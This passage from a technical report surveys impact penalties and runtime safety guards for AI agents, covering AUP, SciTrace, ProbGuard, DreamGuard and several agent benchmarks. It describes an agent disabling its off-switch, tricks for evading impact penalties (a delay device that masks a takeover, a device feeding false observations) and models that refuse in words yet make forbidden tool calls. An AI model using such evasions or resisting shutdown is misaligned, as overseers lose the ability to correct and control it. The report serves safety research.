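Another rule in the proposal would usually restrict the agents before the budget ran out. Sahoo rates human control over the agents by the lowest of six measures, including the share of the irreversibility budget remaining. If that rating falls below 0.6, the agents may take only reversible actions. When the budget measure is based on a drone's own budget, the restriction begins once the drone has used more than 2.0 of its 5.0 points, so the commander's real limit is less than half the stated one.

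Mohammadi and Bindschaedler argue that an additive cap like Sahoo's suits settings with few actions and close human supervision, but not large fleets whose agents may split payments, mislabel them or suffer losses together. Their own ledger is also additive, and it also fails when losses rise together. Its advantage is that it charges in dollars, so a company can compare a charge of $10,400 with what an order eventually lost and correct the price. A commander who sees a drone use 0.4 points has no comparable loss to check that figure against.

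## Penalties on an agent's total impact

The purchasing company can charge for a loss only if someone has put a price on it. In 2018, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner proposed a penalty that doesn't need a list of possible losses. It is an *impact measure*, a number for how much an agent changes things, for better or worse. Turner defines impact as a change in what the agent could go on to achieve. His method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), therefore penalises both burning down a warehouse, which reduces what the agent could achieve, and taking over a power station, which increases it.

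The reasoning is that designers always leave something out of the goal they give an agent, and an agent that keeps many other goals within reach is less likely to ruin whatever they left out. Ideally AUP would protect what people can achieve, but that is hard to formalise, so it protects the agent's own abilities, on the assumption that the two roughly go together.

### What AUP charges for a step

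AUP needs a set of auxiliary goals, each of which scores outcomes from 0 to 1. Let Q_u(a) be the best expected score the agent could reach on goal u after taking action a, and let w_u be the weight of that goal, with weights that total 1. The charge for a step is

penalty(a) = Σ_u w_u × |Q_u(nothing) − Q_u(a)|

The agent ranks plans by

score = value − (sum of step penalties) ÷ (N × unit)

The value, also from 0 to 1, measures how well the plan serves the agent's main goal. The unit is the penalty for a trivial action, such as making one paperclip, and N is the number of units the designer allows.

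In one of Turner's examples, an agent that wants to paint the next square stands beside a bucket of paint and a closet with a one-way door. It has four equally weighted auxiliary goals: the square painted, the square unpainted, being in the closet, and being outside it. When N is 1 and the unit is 0.5, the options score as follows.

| Action | Goals it puts out of reach | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
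| Do nothing | none | 0 | 0 |
| Knock over the paint | unpainted square | 0.25 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Enter the closet | painted square, being outside | 0.5 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

The agent knocks over the paint and then stops.

The penalty for gaining ability can be larger than the penalty for losing it. Suppose an agent is 95% sure that a person is about to switch it off, after which it would score 0 on every goal. Disabling the switch raises its expected score on each auxiliary goal from 0.05 to 1. The penalty is therefore 0.95, or 1.9 after dividing by 0.5. No plan can be worth that much, so the agent lets the person switch it off.

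AUP sums one penalty per step, but each penalty depends on the earlier steps, like the penalties for added harm in the discussion of Markov rewards. If the only auxiliary goal in the database example is "still have the customer data on Friday", migrating with backups adds no penalty, because the agent could restore the data after a failure. Migrating after deleting the backups lowers the best expected score from 1 to 0.98, a penalty of 0.02. The sum therefore ranks the two orders correctly, provided that the agent's model of the world includes the fact that backups can restore lost data.

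Turner tested AUP in seven small grid worlds, where agents had to avoid side effects such as breaking a vase or pushing a block irretrievably into a corner. He took the results as support for the basic idea. A version that learned by trial and error had trouble in two of the seven because it could look only one step ahead when comparing the effects of waiting.

### How much impact to allow

Turner posts online as TurnTrout, and TurnTrout (2020), in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, asks how a designer should set the limit. The example is Frank, a capable AI with orders to fetch the pinkest object it can find. An object's pinkness stands for a plan's value under the goal that the designers wrote down, and its distance from Frank stands for the plan's impact. Some very pink objects are dangerous. The post assumes that the impact measure has three properties:

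- it is easy to specify
- it puts catastrophic plans far away
- it puts reasonable plans nearby

With u for a plan's value, I for its impact and R for a number that the designer chooses, Frank can follow either of two rules:

- scaled: choose the plan with the highest u − I/R
- budget: choose the plan with the highest u among those with I ≤ R

These two rules are the penalty and the budget from the start of the report, applied to impact. Under both, a larger R lets Frank accept more impact. Suppose an ordinary pink object has a value of 0.6 and an impact of 1, while a dangerous one has a value of 1 and an impact of 10. Under the budget rule, Frank fetches the ordinary object once R reaches 1 and the dangerous one once R reaches 10. Under the scaled rule, Frank fetches the ordinary object once R reaches about 1.7 and the dangerous one once R reaches 22.5. The scaled rule therefore leaves more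 room for error in setting R, because its safe range spans a factor of 13.5 instead of 10.

The extra room comes from a theorem that TurnTrout calls "Deals get worse over time". Suppose someone whose time is worth $10 an hour can earn either $20 for an hour of mowing or $45 for a four-hour newspaper round. They would choose the mowing, even though the round pays $11.25 an hour, because switching to the round brings in only $25 more for three more hours, or $8.33 an hour. In general, once a better deal has replaced the original choice, a more valuable option that was a worse deal becomes harder to justify. The dangerous object would beat doing nothing at R = 10, but by then Frank prefers the ordinary object, so the dangerous one has to beat that instead.

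Designers won't know the value and impact of every plan, so the post also proves a guarantee that needs only rough figures. Suppose every catastrophic plan has at least ten times the impact of any reasonable plan, and the reasonable plans differ in value by at least 0.3. Then the agent can't choose a catastrophic plan until R is at least 10 × 0.3 = 3 times the level at which it has chosen a reasonable one. A designer can start with R at the impact of making one paperclip and raise it in small increments until the agent becomes useful. The guarantee depends on the claim about catastrophes, which the designer has to argue for informally.

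In a comment on the post, Donald Hobson preferred a budget, because a plan with an impact of 10⁵⁰ and a value of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would overcome any scaled penalty. TurnTrout replied that values run only from 0 to 1. With that cap, a plan whose impact exceeds R scores below 0, which is worse than doing nothing, so the scaled penalty also acts as a budget.

### Where impact has to add up

Each of these theorems uses a single impact number for the whole plan, so none requires impact to add across the plan's parts. The designer introduces addition when calculating that number from the steps. To apply the results to reinforcement learning, TurnTrout defines a plan's impact as the sum of its step penalties, with later penalties discounted.

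Discounting lowers an agent's total penalty when it splits a change into small steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, a change of 1 made in the first step adds 1 to the penalty, but the same change made in ten steps of 0.1 adds 0.65. If a catastrophe has ten times the impact of a reasonable plan when it happens at once, spreading it over ten steps cuts the ratio to 6.5, and the guaranteed factor of 3 falls to just under 2. Spreading it over more steps cuts the factor further.

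Adding scores also fails if a designer scores several tasks separately from the same starting point, because the scores leave out any interaction between the tasks. For example, if two tasks each delete one of a company's last two copies of a file, neither score includes the loss of the file.

### Doing nothing now, or never having acted

An impact measure needs a *baseline*, a course of events to compare with what the agent does. AUP compares each step with doing nothing at that step, given what the agent has already done. A designer could instead compare the whole plan with never having acted. The table shows both results for a single goal. Attainable scores range from 0 to 1, and each step is scored by its immediate effect.

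| Plan | Sum over steps | Whole plan against never acting |
|---|---|---|
| Ten steps that each lower the attainable score by 0.08 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| One step that lowers it by 0.5 and one that restores it | 1 | 0 |
| A drive with 20 steering corrections, each preventing a fatal crash | 20 | 0 |
| A 100-step takeover with a delay device | about 0 | 0.9 |

In the first plan, splitting the change doesn't affect the total penalty as long as the penalties are added without discounting. If the only limit were a penalty below 0.1 for each step, all ten steps would pass.

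The drive scores 20 because the penalty compares each correction with doing nothing, which at the wheel means letting go and is dangerous. Each correction therefore counts as raising the attainable score from 0 to 1, even though the car would have been safe in the garage if the agent had never set out.

The last plan adapts an objection from a commenter on Turner's proposal. Suppose an agent could seize control of its surroundings in 100 steps, which would raise its attainable score over the next 50 steps from 0.1 to 1. Before starting, it builds a device that sets it back by one step unless it pauses at least once. It then finishes at step 101 whether it pauses once or lets the device delay it. At every step, acting and doing nothing leave it equally able, so the penalty is zero. Turner's 2018 formula guards against some such tricks by also comparing abilities after the agent has waited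 out the rest of the plan. An agent that stopped after 60 steps could finish within the next 50, while one that never started could not, so the delayed comparison would reflect the progress.

When doing nothing leaves abilities unchanged, the sum over steps is an upper bound on the change from the whole plan, because increases and decreases both add to it. The sum can still rank plans wrongly. For example, a plan that shuts off a valve, fixes a pipe and reopens the valve may be penalized for both closing and reopening the valve, even though those two changes cancel out.

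Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had never acted avoids that double penalty but creates a worse incentive. In another of Turner's grid worlds, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the agent had never acted, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as impact. The agent can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to bring its impact down to zero. Under AUP, putting the vase back adds another penalty and can't lower the total, because no penalty is ever negative.

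### Objections and Turner's later view

One critic of Turner's proposal doubted that an AUP agent could do anything useful, and pointed out that a penalty of 1.01 on every action would meet all but one of Turner's criteria while producing an agent that never acts. To address the general problem of usefulness, Turner proposed starting with a small N and raising it until the agent is useful. He conceded that this would tempt greedy operators to raise N too far, but he saw no way to find the right level automatically.

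Another critic asked whether an agent that expected people to confine it would be penalised more for seizing control or for allowing the confinement. Turner said seizing control, because the agent would be confined if it did nothing. A different reply questioned whether gains in ability should be penalised at all. The penalty treats a shutdown button the same way whether it is a signal from a supervisor, which the agent should respect, or just an obstacle, which it should remove.

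Critics also found ways for an agent to evade the penalty. For example, it could build a device that feeds it whatever observations keep its auxiliary goals looking attainable, and then pursue its main goal without restraint. Turner suggested also penalising any action that doesn't bring the main goal closer than doing nothing would. He expected this to rule out such tricks, because building the device doesn't itself serve the main goal, but he had no proof.

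Turner later wrote that the 2018 post had communicated its main insights badly. He restated the idea more narrowly, saying that seeking power is the worst part of goal-directed behaviour, so an agent should be penalised for becoming more able to achieve its own goal. Later still, he added a warning that the post treats reward functions as if they specified an agent's goals, which he now considers a misconception. He now thinks that rewards instead shape what an agent learns during training.

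Turner also collected arguments against this line of research. One objection, from a reply in *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, is that side effects are hard to separate from an action's other consequences, and that minimising them would also remove good ones. His own list includes competitive pressure, since the first developer to set the limit too high, or to drop it, could undo everyone else's caution. He also lists a concern from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who expects things to go wrong gradually over months or years, in a world that AI is already changing fast. The bad outcomes might then have no higher impact than the changes people wanted.

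### Two skiers and a threshold

Moral philosophers face a version of the same problem when limits apply to one act at a time. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson, 2006) challenges theories that absolutely forbid certain acts, such as killing an innocent person. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) sets out the options such a theory has for acts that might be of the forbidden kind. The theory would forbid nearly everything if it ruled out acts with any chance of being wrong, and almost nothing if it ruled out only acts certain to be wrong. The remaining option is to set a threshold t and forbid any act whose probability of being wrong is above t, whatever its benefits.

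Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* presents the counterexample using two skiers on separate paths down a mountain. Each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people, and the only way to save either group is to shoot the skier responsible. Shooting a deliberate killer is permissible, but shooting someone who doesn't know about the danger is absolutely forbidden. Each skier has the same probability p of being innocent, independently of the other, and p is just below t.

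Suppose t is 10% and p is 9%. Under the theory, shooting either skier alone is permissible, but shooting both is forbidden because the probability that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.91² = 17.2%.

Huemer also gives the reverse case, in which a theory says that creating a masterpiece outweighs any amount of poverty relief. A donor has $20,000, and two artists each need $10,000. With the money, each artist's probability of producing a masterpiece would be just below the threshold t. The theory implies that each gift is a mistake on its own, because the money should go to the poor, but that the donor should support both artists, because the two gifts together pass the threshold. Huemer applies the same problem to criminal trials. However high the standard of proof, a court system that convicts enough people will almost certainly convict someone innocent, so a ban on knowingly punishing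 the innocent seems to rule out having courts.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that moral constraints protect individual people, not sums of people. Each skier has a claim not to be shot if the chance of innocence is too high, and neither claim is stronger because someone else is also at risk. On this view, no one has a claim based on the 17.2%, and shooting both is permissible. The reply works better for rights than for damage, since a company that loses its data is harmed just as much whether or not each step was acceptable on its own.

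Even if the threshold applies to each person separately, someone has to choose its level, and *The Implementation Problem for Deontology* (Jackson and Smith, 2016) objects that any choice seems arbitrary. Tarsney tries to derive the threshold. In his example, someone who would rather watch a game may have promised to help a friend paint a house. If the probability of a promise is 50% or more, helping is at least as likely as watching the game to reach any given amount of moral and personal value, and more likely to reach some amounts. Watching the game would then be irrational, which gives a threshold of 50%. He admits that this looks far too lax for a judge with a 49% chance of punishing an innocent person, although other principles could demand more caution.

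Tarsney responds to the skiers case by arguing that the theory should assess only single choices, and that the status of a combination depends on the status of the choices in it. If each shooting is permissible, so is the pair. But it is hard to decide what counts as a single choice. Suppose a marksman could hit both skiers with one bullet. Tarsney counts this as two choices if the marksman could have shot either skier alone. If the only options are to shoot both or neither, shooting both is one choice with a 17.2% risk, and it is forbidden. Shooting both skiers is therefore permissible only for someone who could have spared one of them. Tarsney calls this result extremely counterintuitive but accepts it as a drawback of his view.

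The conflict disappears if the theory weighs expected wrongs against expected benefits instead of using a threshold. Each shooting saves ten people and causes 0.09 expected innocent deaths, while the pair saves twenty and causes 0.18, so whatever justifies one shooting justifies both. Lazar's *In dubious battle* considers combining moral constraints with decision theory in this way, after rejecting a threshold modelled on proof beyond reasonable doubt. Tarsney objects that such a theory gives up most of what made the constraints distinctive, because a large enough benefit could outweigh any of them.

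## Judging a chain of tool calls as a whole

A limit on each separate act, like a fixed penalty for each step, doesn't account for how the acts combine. A safety check can do so by judging each tool call together with the calls before it. In the June 2026 preprint *SciTrace*, Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues built such a check for AI agents that do scientific research. These agents think up a study, run it with tools such as databases and simulators, write a paper and review it.

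An earlier system, SafeScientist, has a filter at each of these stages and a monitor for tool calls. But the filters don't pass warnings to later stages, and the monitor approves or rejects each call without considering the earlier ones. SciTrace adds a shared record of warnings and a verifier that reads the full history of calls.

### Three judgements in one score

Before each call runs, the verifier has a language model answer three questions:

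- request: is the research request itself harmful?
- combination: does this call, together with all the earlier ones, form a dangerous chain?
- call: is this call safe, uncertain or unsafe on its own?

The score is

score = 0.4 × (harmful request) + 0.4 × (dangerous combination) + call rating

The first two terms count 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the call rating is 0 for safe, 0.1 for uncertain and 0.2 for unsafe. The verifier allows a call that scores below 0.4, modifies one that scores 0.4 to 0.5, and blocks anything higher.

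| Harmful request or dangerous combination | Call safe | Call uncertain | Call unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, allow | 0.1, allow | 0.2, allow |
| One of them | 0.4, modify | 0.5, modify | 0.6, block |
| Both | 0.8, block | 0.9, block | 1.0, block |

If the calls form a dangerous combination but the latest call is safe on its own, the score is 0.4 and the verifier modifies the call. If the latest call is also unsafe, the score is 0.6 and the verifier blocks it.

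RACG sums per-tool penalties over the steps of a plan, whereas this score sums three judgements about a single moment. One of those judgements covers the whole chain, so the score can reflect an interaction between steps, and using many harmless tools doesn't raise it. Unlike the Chinese Wall, this method doesn't require anyone to list the dangerous combinations in advance, but the language model has to recognise them.

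In one of the paper's examples, an agent designs a clinical trial. It searches the literature, models a range of doses and drafts a protocol that raises the dose quickly and checks patients once a month. SafeScientist's monitor approved all three calls. SciTrace's verifier classified the combination as dangerous and the last call as uncertain, which gives a value of 0.5. It changed the protocol to include weekly checks and a lower maximum dose.

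The verifier could also distinguish the two orders in the database example. If the agent has deleted the backups and now proposes to migrate, the request is harmless and the migration is an ordinary call, but the combination is dangerous. The score is 0.4, and the verifier could have the agent make a new backup first. If the agent migrates first and deletes the backups afterwards, nothing needs changing.

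However, the score is a poor measure of how much harm a chain would do. A chain that could lose an hour's work and one that could lose the customer database both score 0.4 if the model rates both dangerous, so a planner couldn't use the score to choose between them. The weights also mean that a bad rating for a single call is never enough to block that call. An unsafe call on a harmless request scores 0.2, and the verifier allows it unless the combination is dangerous too.

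SciTrace's shared record of warnings has five levels, from "safe" to "block". The overall level is that of the most serious warning so far, not a sum, and it rises one step further if certain pairs of risks both appear. Repeating a mild warning therefore doesn't raise the level automatically, but the language model reads the record at every stage and may rate the next risk more severely because of it. In a test where one agent tried to talk others into harmful research, SciTrace rejected 65.2% of the attempts and SafeScientist 39.1%.

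### What the verifier caught and missed

Swaminathan and colleagues tested SciTrace on 240 high-risk research tasks and 120 risky tool tasks in six sciences, using four language models from 2024. SciTrace raised the share of safe tool calls by an average of 14.3 percentage points over SafeScientist, to about 93%. With one of the models, Qwen2.5-72B, they also tried the two parts separately:

| Version | Safe tool calls |
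|---|---|
| SafeScientist | 78.1% |
| With the shared record | 79.2% |
| With the verifier | 89.7% |
| With both | 92.5% |

Nearly all the improvement comes from the verifier. To see how much of that depends on judging the combination of calls, the researchers set that judgement's weight to zero, and the share of safe calls fell from 92.5% to 86.0%. But they also raised the weight on harmful requests to 0.6 and the weight on the single call to 0.4, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of judging the combination.

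A more direct test used 80 tasks in which SafeScientist's monitor had approved every call but GPT-4o judged the whole chain unsafe. These chains averaged 3.5 calls. SciTrace's verifier flagged 63 of them (78.8%). It did best in biology, medicine, materials science and chemistry, at 81% to 83%, and worst in information science, where it flagged 9 of 14. In one chain it missed, an agent auditing a company's systems looked up the staff directory, matched the names to publications and fetched salary bands. Together, the results formed a sensitive profile of each employee, but the verifier gave the chain a score of 0. The researchers think their verifier works better on chains that end in a physical product than on chains that piece together personal data.

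The 78.8% figure covers only chains that SafeScientist missed and GPT-4o detected, so it excludes any that both missed. In an informal check on 60 tasks, the correlation between GPT-4o's safety scores and people's was about 0.81 in biology and chemistry but 0.62 in physics and materials science. The verifier runs on the same language model as the agent, so the two may miss the same risks.

All the benchmark's tasks are risky, so the paper gives no rate of false alarms on ordinary research. The checks slowed each research run by 37% to 44%.

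Small differences in these results may mean little. No call can score between 0.6 and 0.8, so blocking every call above 0.6 should have the same effect as blocking every call above 0.7, but the reported results are 90.8% and 88.8% safe calls. Either the results vary by about two points from run to run, or the program doesn't quite follow the formula.

### Estimating the chance of an unsafe state

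SciTrace's verifier may not flag a dangerous chain until the agent proposes the call that completes it. In *ProbGuard*, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) try to warn earlier by estimating how likely a run is to become unsafe. They use a *Markov chain*, a set of states with the probability of moving from each state to each of the others. A designer picks a few yes-or-no facts to define the states and marks some states as unsafe. For a household robot, the facts could be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for more than ten minutes. The unsafe state is the one where the stove is on and the robot has been away that long.

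ProbGuard learns the probabilities by counting moves in recorded runs. If the recordings contain N moves out of state s, n of them to state s′, and the designer permits k different moves from s, then

P(s → s′) = (n + 1) ÷ (N + k)

The added 1 keeps a permitted move that never appears in the recordings from having a probability of zero. The program uses these probabilities to calculate the chance that the run never reaches an unsafe state, and it intervenes when that chance falls below a threshold θ.

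Suppose the recordings contain 20 moments when the robot was away with the stove on. At the next moment, it was back in the kitchen 14 times, still away but within the limit 4 times, and over the limit twice. Leaving out the added 1s, let x be the chance that it goes over the limit before it returns. Then x = 0.1 + 0.2x, so x is 12.5%. The chance of staying safe on this trip is 87.5%, so with θ at 0.9 the robot would get a warning.

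Wang and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated self-driving car in seven scenarios that ended in a collision or a traffic violation. With θ at 0.3, ProbGuard warned before every violation and raised no false alarms on a separate set of safe drives. The average warning time ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds and was under a second in three of the seven scenarios. The calculation takes about 0.1 seconds, so the shortest warning would come too late. Stricter thresholds gave more time in some scenarios, up to 38.66 seconds with θ at 0.7, but the false alarm rate on safe drives rose to 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7.

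The second test used a household agent running on GPT-4o-mini. ProbGuard either stopped the agent or warned it and let it think again.

| Response | θ | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warning at 0.9 was safer and more useful than stopping at 0.5. Stopping at 0.9 prevented most unsafe runs, but mainly by keeping the agent from doing much.

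Like an exact additive score, ProbGuard requires the state to record every fact that matters. If the states in the database example didn't record whether backups exist, ProbGuard would give every migration the same chance of disaster, averaged over the recorded runs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and their statistical guarantee doesn't cover it. The guarantee also needs far more data than the 30 runs per scenario or task they used. Getting within 10 percentage points of the true probability, with 95% confidence, would take 185 to 1,016 recorded drives, and a stronger version of the guarantee would take 530 to about 100,000 household runs.

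### Learning what to remember

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026), an August preprint, trains a small neural network to keep its own summary of a run instead of relying on facts chosen by hand. The network is a *world model*, meaning that it predicts how a situation will change. At each step, it receives the task, the latest observation and the proposed action. It then updates its summary, predicts the situation after the action and produces two scores from 0 to 1. The immediate score estimates whether the action would do harm now, and the accumulated score estimates whether the run is approaching harm.

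The researchers trained the accumulated score on runs with a known harmful step. The target was 1 at that step and the step before it, 0.51 two steps before, 0.26 three steps before, and 0 earlier than that. DreamGuard then smooths this score in two ways, with a running average that gives less weight to older steps and with a plain average over the last few. It combines the immediate score p₁ with the two averages p₂ and p₃, using weights w:

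S = 1 − (1 − w₁p₁)(1 − w₂p₂)(1 − w₃p₃)

With all the weights at 1 and scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, S is 0.61, whereas the plain sum would be 0.8. S uses the formula for the chance that at least one of three independent failures happens, but it isn't a real probability here because p₂ and p₃ come from the same scores.

DreamGuard therefore sets its alarm level using a collection of safe runs. It records the highest S in each run and sets the level so that only a small share of the runs exceed it. Because each run contributes one value, the method limits false alarms per run rather than per step. DreamGuard blocks an action if the immediate score is too high and holds the action if S is too high.

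The researchers trained the system on SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which risk builds up over several steps, and used the same alarm levels on three others:

| Benchmark | Unsafe runs flagged | False alarms on safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |

The SafetyDrift percentages are consistent with a test set of 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs, with one mistake in each group. If the test set was that small, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 19%, at 95% confidence.

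When unsafe runs are rare, even a fairly low false alarm rate can make most alarms false. Suppose one run in a hundred is unsafe and DreamGuard performs as it did on ASSE-Security, which covers data leaks and unauthorised access. In 10,000 runs, it would flag 77 of the 100 unsafe ones and about 970 of the 9,900 safe ones, so only about 7% of its alarms would be real.

On SafetyDrift, DreamGuard raised its alarm an average of 3.6 steps before the harmful one. This is surprising, because the training target was 0 when the harmful step was more than three steps away. The network may have detected dangerous tasks from the instruction rather than from the steps that followed. On ASSE-Security, it flagged only 34.8% of unsafe runs before the harmful step. An alarm at the harmful step itself can still prevent the harm, since the check comes before the action, but it leaves the agent fewer alternatives.

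Removing the accumulated score made DreamGuard flag more unsafe runs on ASSE-Security, 83.4% instead of 77.2%, but raised its false alarm rate from 9.8% to 24.9%. The main benefit of tracking accumulated risk in this test was therefore fewer false alarms. ASSE-Security mostly contains immediate dangers, so the effect might differ where risk builds up slowly.

Lin and colleagues also ran DreamGuard alongside an agent based on GPT-5.1. With DreamGuard, the agent stayed safe on 35 of 48 dangerous tasks and completed 47 of 52 harmless ones. Without a guard, it stayed safe on only 9 dangerous tasks and completed 49 harmless ones. With a rival system, it stayed safe on 32 dangerous tasks and completed 47 harmless ones. DreamGuard takes about 25 milliseconds per check, far less than methods that have a language model reason about every action.

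### How well language models judge a long plan

The language model in an agent could also detect a dangerous chain without a separate guard. *LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models for this on 570 long tasks with simulated tools. Each task has its own safety criteria, and a run counts as safe only if every step meets them. Some tasks come from an honest user who gives vague or badly ordered instructions, and others from an attacker.

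| Risk | Average safe rate | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in a dangerous order | 28.7% | 61.8% |
| False assumptions about a vague request | 7.4% | 26.5% |
| Harmful goal split into harmless-looking tasks | 33.8% | 98.5% |
| Malicious instructions in files or tool results | 27.3% | 93.9% |

Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the best result in every row except false assumptions, where GPT-5.1 did best. Claude almost always stayed safe when an attacker had split up a harmful goal, but it failed on more than a third of the tasks where the danger came from the order of the steps. Being good at spotting malice doesn't seem to make a model good at foreseeing accidents, such as deleting the backups before a migration. The averages include some small models, and the newest models tested date from late 2025, so current ones may do better.

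Prompts that told the models to ask about ambiguities or that described common attacks gave limited and inconsistent gains. In a small side test on ten ordering tasks, bundling the tools into reusable skills raised the safe rate for three of six models and did not change it for the other three.

Judging a finished chain is easier than judging one in progress. The benchmark uses the language model DeepSeek-R1 to judge its runs. Two people checked 216 of the runs and agreed on 210, and DeepSeek-R1 gave the same verdict as they did on 202 of those 210 (96%). But DeepSeek-R1 had the complete record and a description of what would make that run unsafe, and a guard deciding whether to allow the next call has neither.

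In *AURA-Eval*, a September 2026 preprint unrelated to the AURA scoring framework, Shang, Androna and colleagues tested how models respond to a risk partway through a task. They took 157 recorded runs in which an agent faced an accidental risk and cut each one off where the risk first appeared. For 54 of the runs, they also made a version that stops just before the agent would act. The model being tested then wrote the next thought and action. The researchers also varied one feature of the situation at a time, such as how many people the action affects, whether anyone reviews it and whether it can be undone. This gave 1,249 test items, which they put to 20 models. A panel of language models judged whether each response recognised the risk and whether the action was safe.

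Many items come in pairs. In one version, the agent can safely do what the user asked, and in the other it can't, so it has to refuse, ask or suggest something else.

| Models | Unsafe actions when a safe way exists | Unsafe actions when none exists |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 5.4–7.4% | 26.8–40.0% |
| General open-weight | 12.0–21.5% | 57.9–82.6% |

The pairs also test for needless caution, because a model that refused everything would seem safe in both versions. Frontier models rarely refused when they could do the task safely.

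Removing the review before an action turned 52.3% of previously safe responses into unsafe ones. An agent may propose the same command with or without the review, but without it nobody can catch the command before it takes effect. A fixed risk score for the command would not reflect this difference.

Noticing a risk made safe behaviour more likely but didn't guarantee it. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found 219 cases where models refused a request in words but still made the forbidden tool call, even though their instructions told them to check that each action was authorised. A guard therefore has to judge the proposed call itself, whatever the agent writes about it.

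### Before the first step and along the way

If an agent writes out a complete plan, a verifier can check before any step runs whether the request is harmful, whether the plan contains a forbidden combination, and whether it deletes the backups before migrating the database. At that point, the agent can still rent storage instead of deleting the backups to free space. SciTrace's verifier checks one call at a time, so it might flag only the migration, after the backups are gone. The agent could then make a new backup, but that would use up some of the space it had just freed. A designer could apply SciTrace's three questions to a complete plan, although the paper doesn't test this.

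Other risks depend on what the agent finds while carrying out the plan. In an example from Shang and colleagues, a smart-home agent has to switch devices off and first retrieves a list of them. The list includes a refrigerator and a security camera, which should stay on. A verifier couldn't detect this problem from the plan alone ("list the devices, then switch them off"). It also couldn't detect malicious instructions in a file that the agent hasn't opened yet, or a change in the system between the agent's check and its action. On tasks with such a change, the models that Chen and colleagues tested stayed safe 31.4% of the time.

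An agent can use both kinds of check, choosing among complete plans at the start and judging each call again as results come in. The later checks should consider the results of earlier calls as well as their names, because a "delete" command that failed leaves the backups in place. Mistakes also do more harm at that stage. If a false alarm comes before the first step, the agent only has to find another plan, but one halfway through a migration could leave the company with part of its data in each system.
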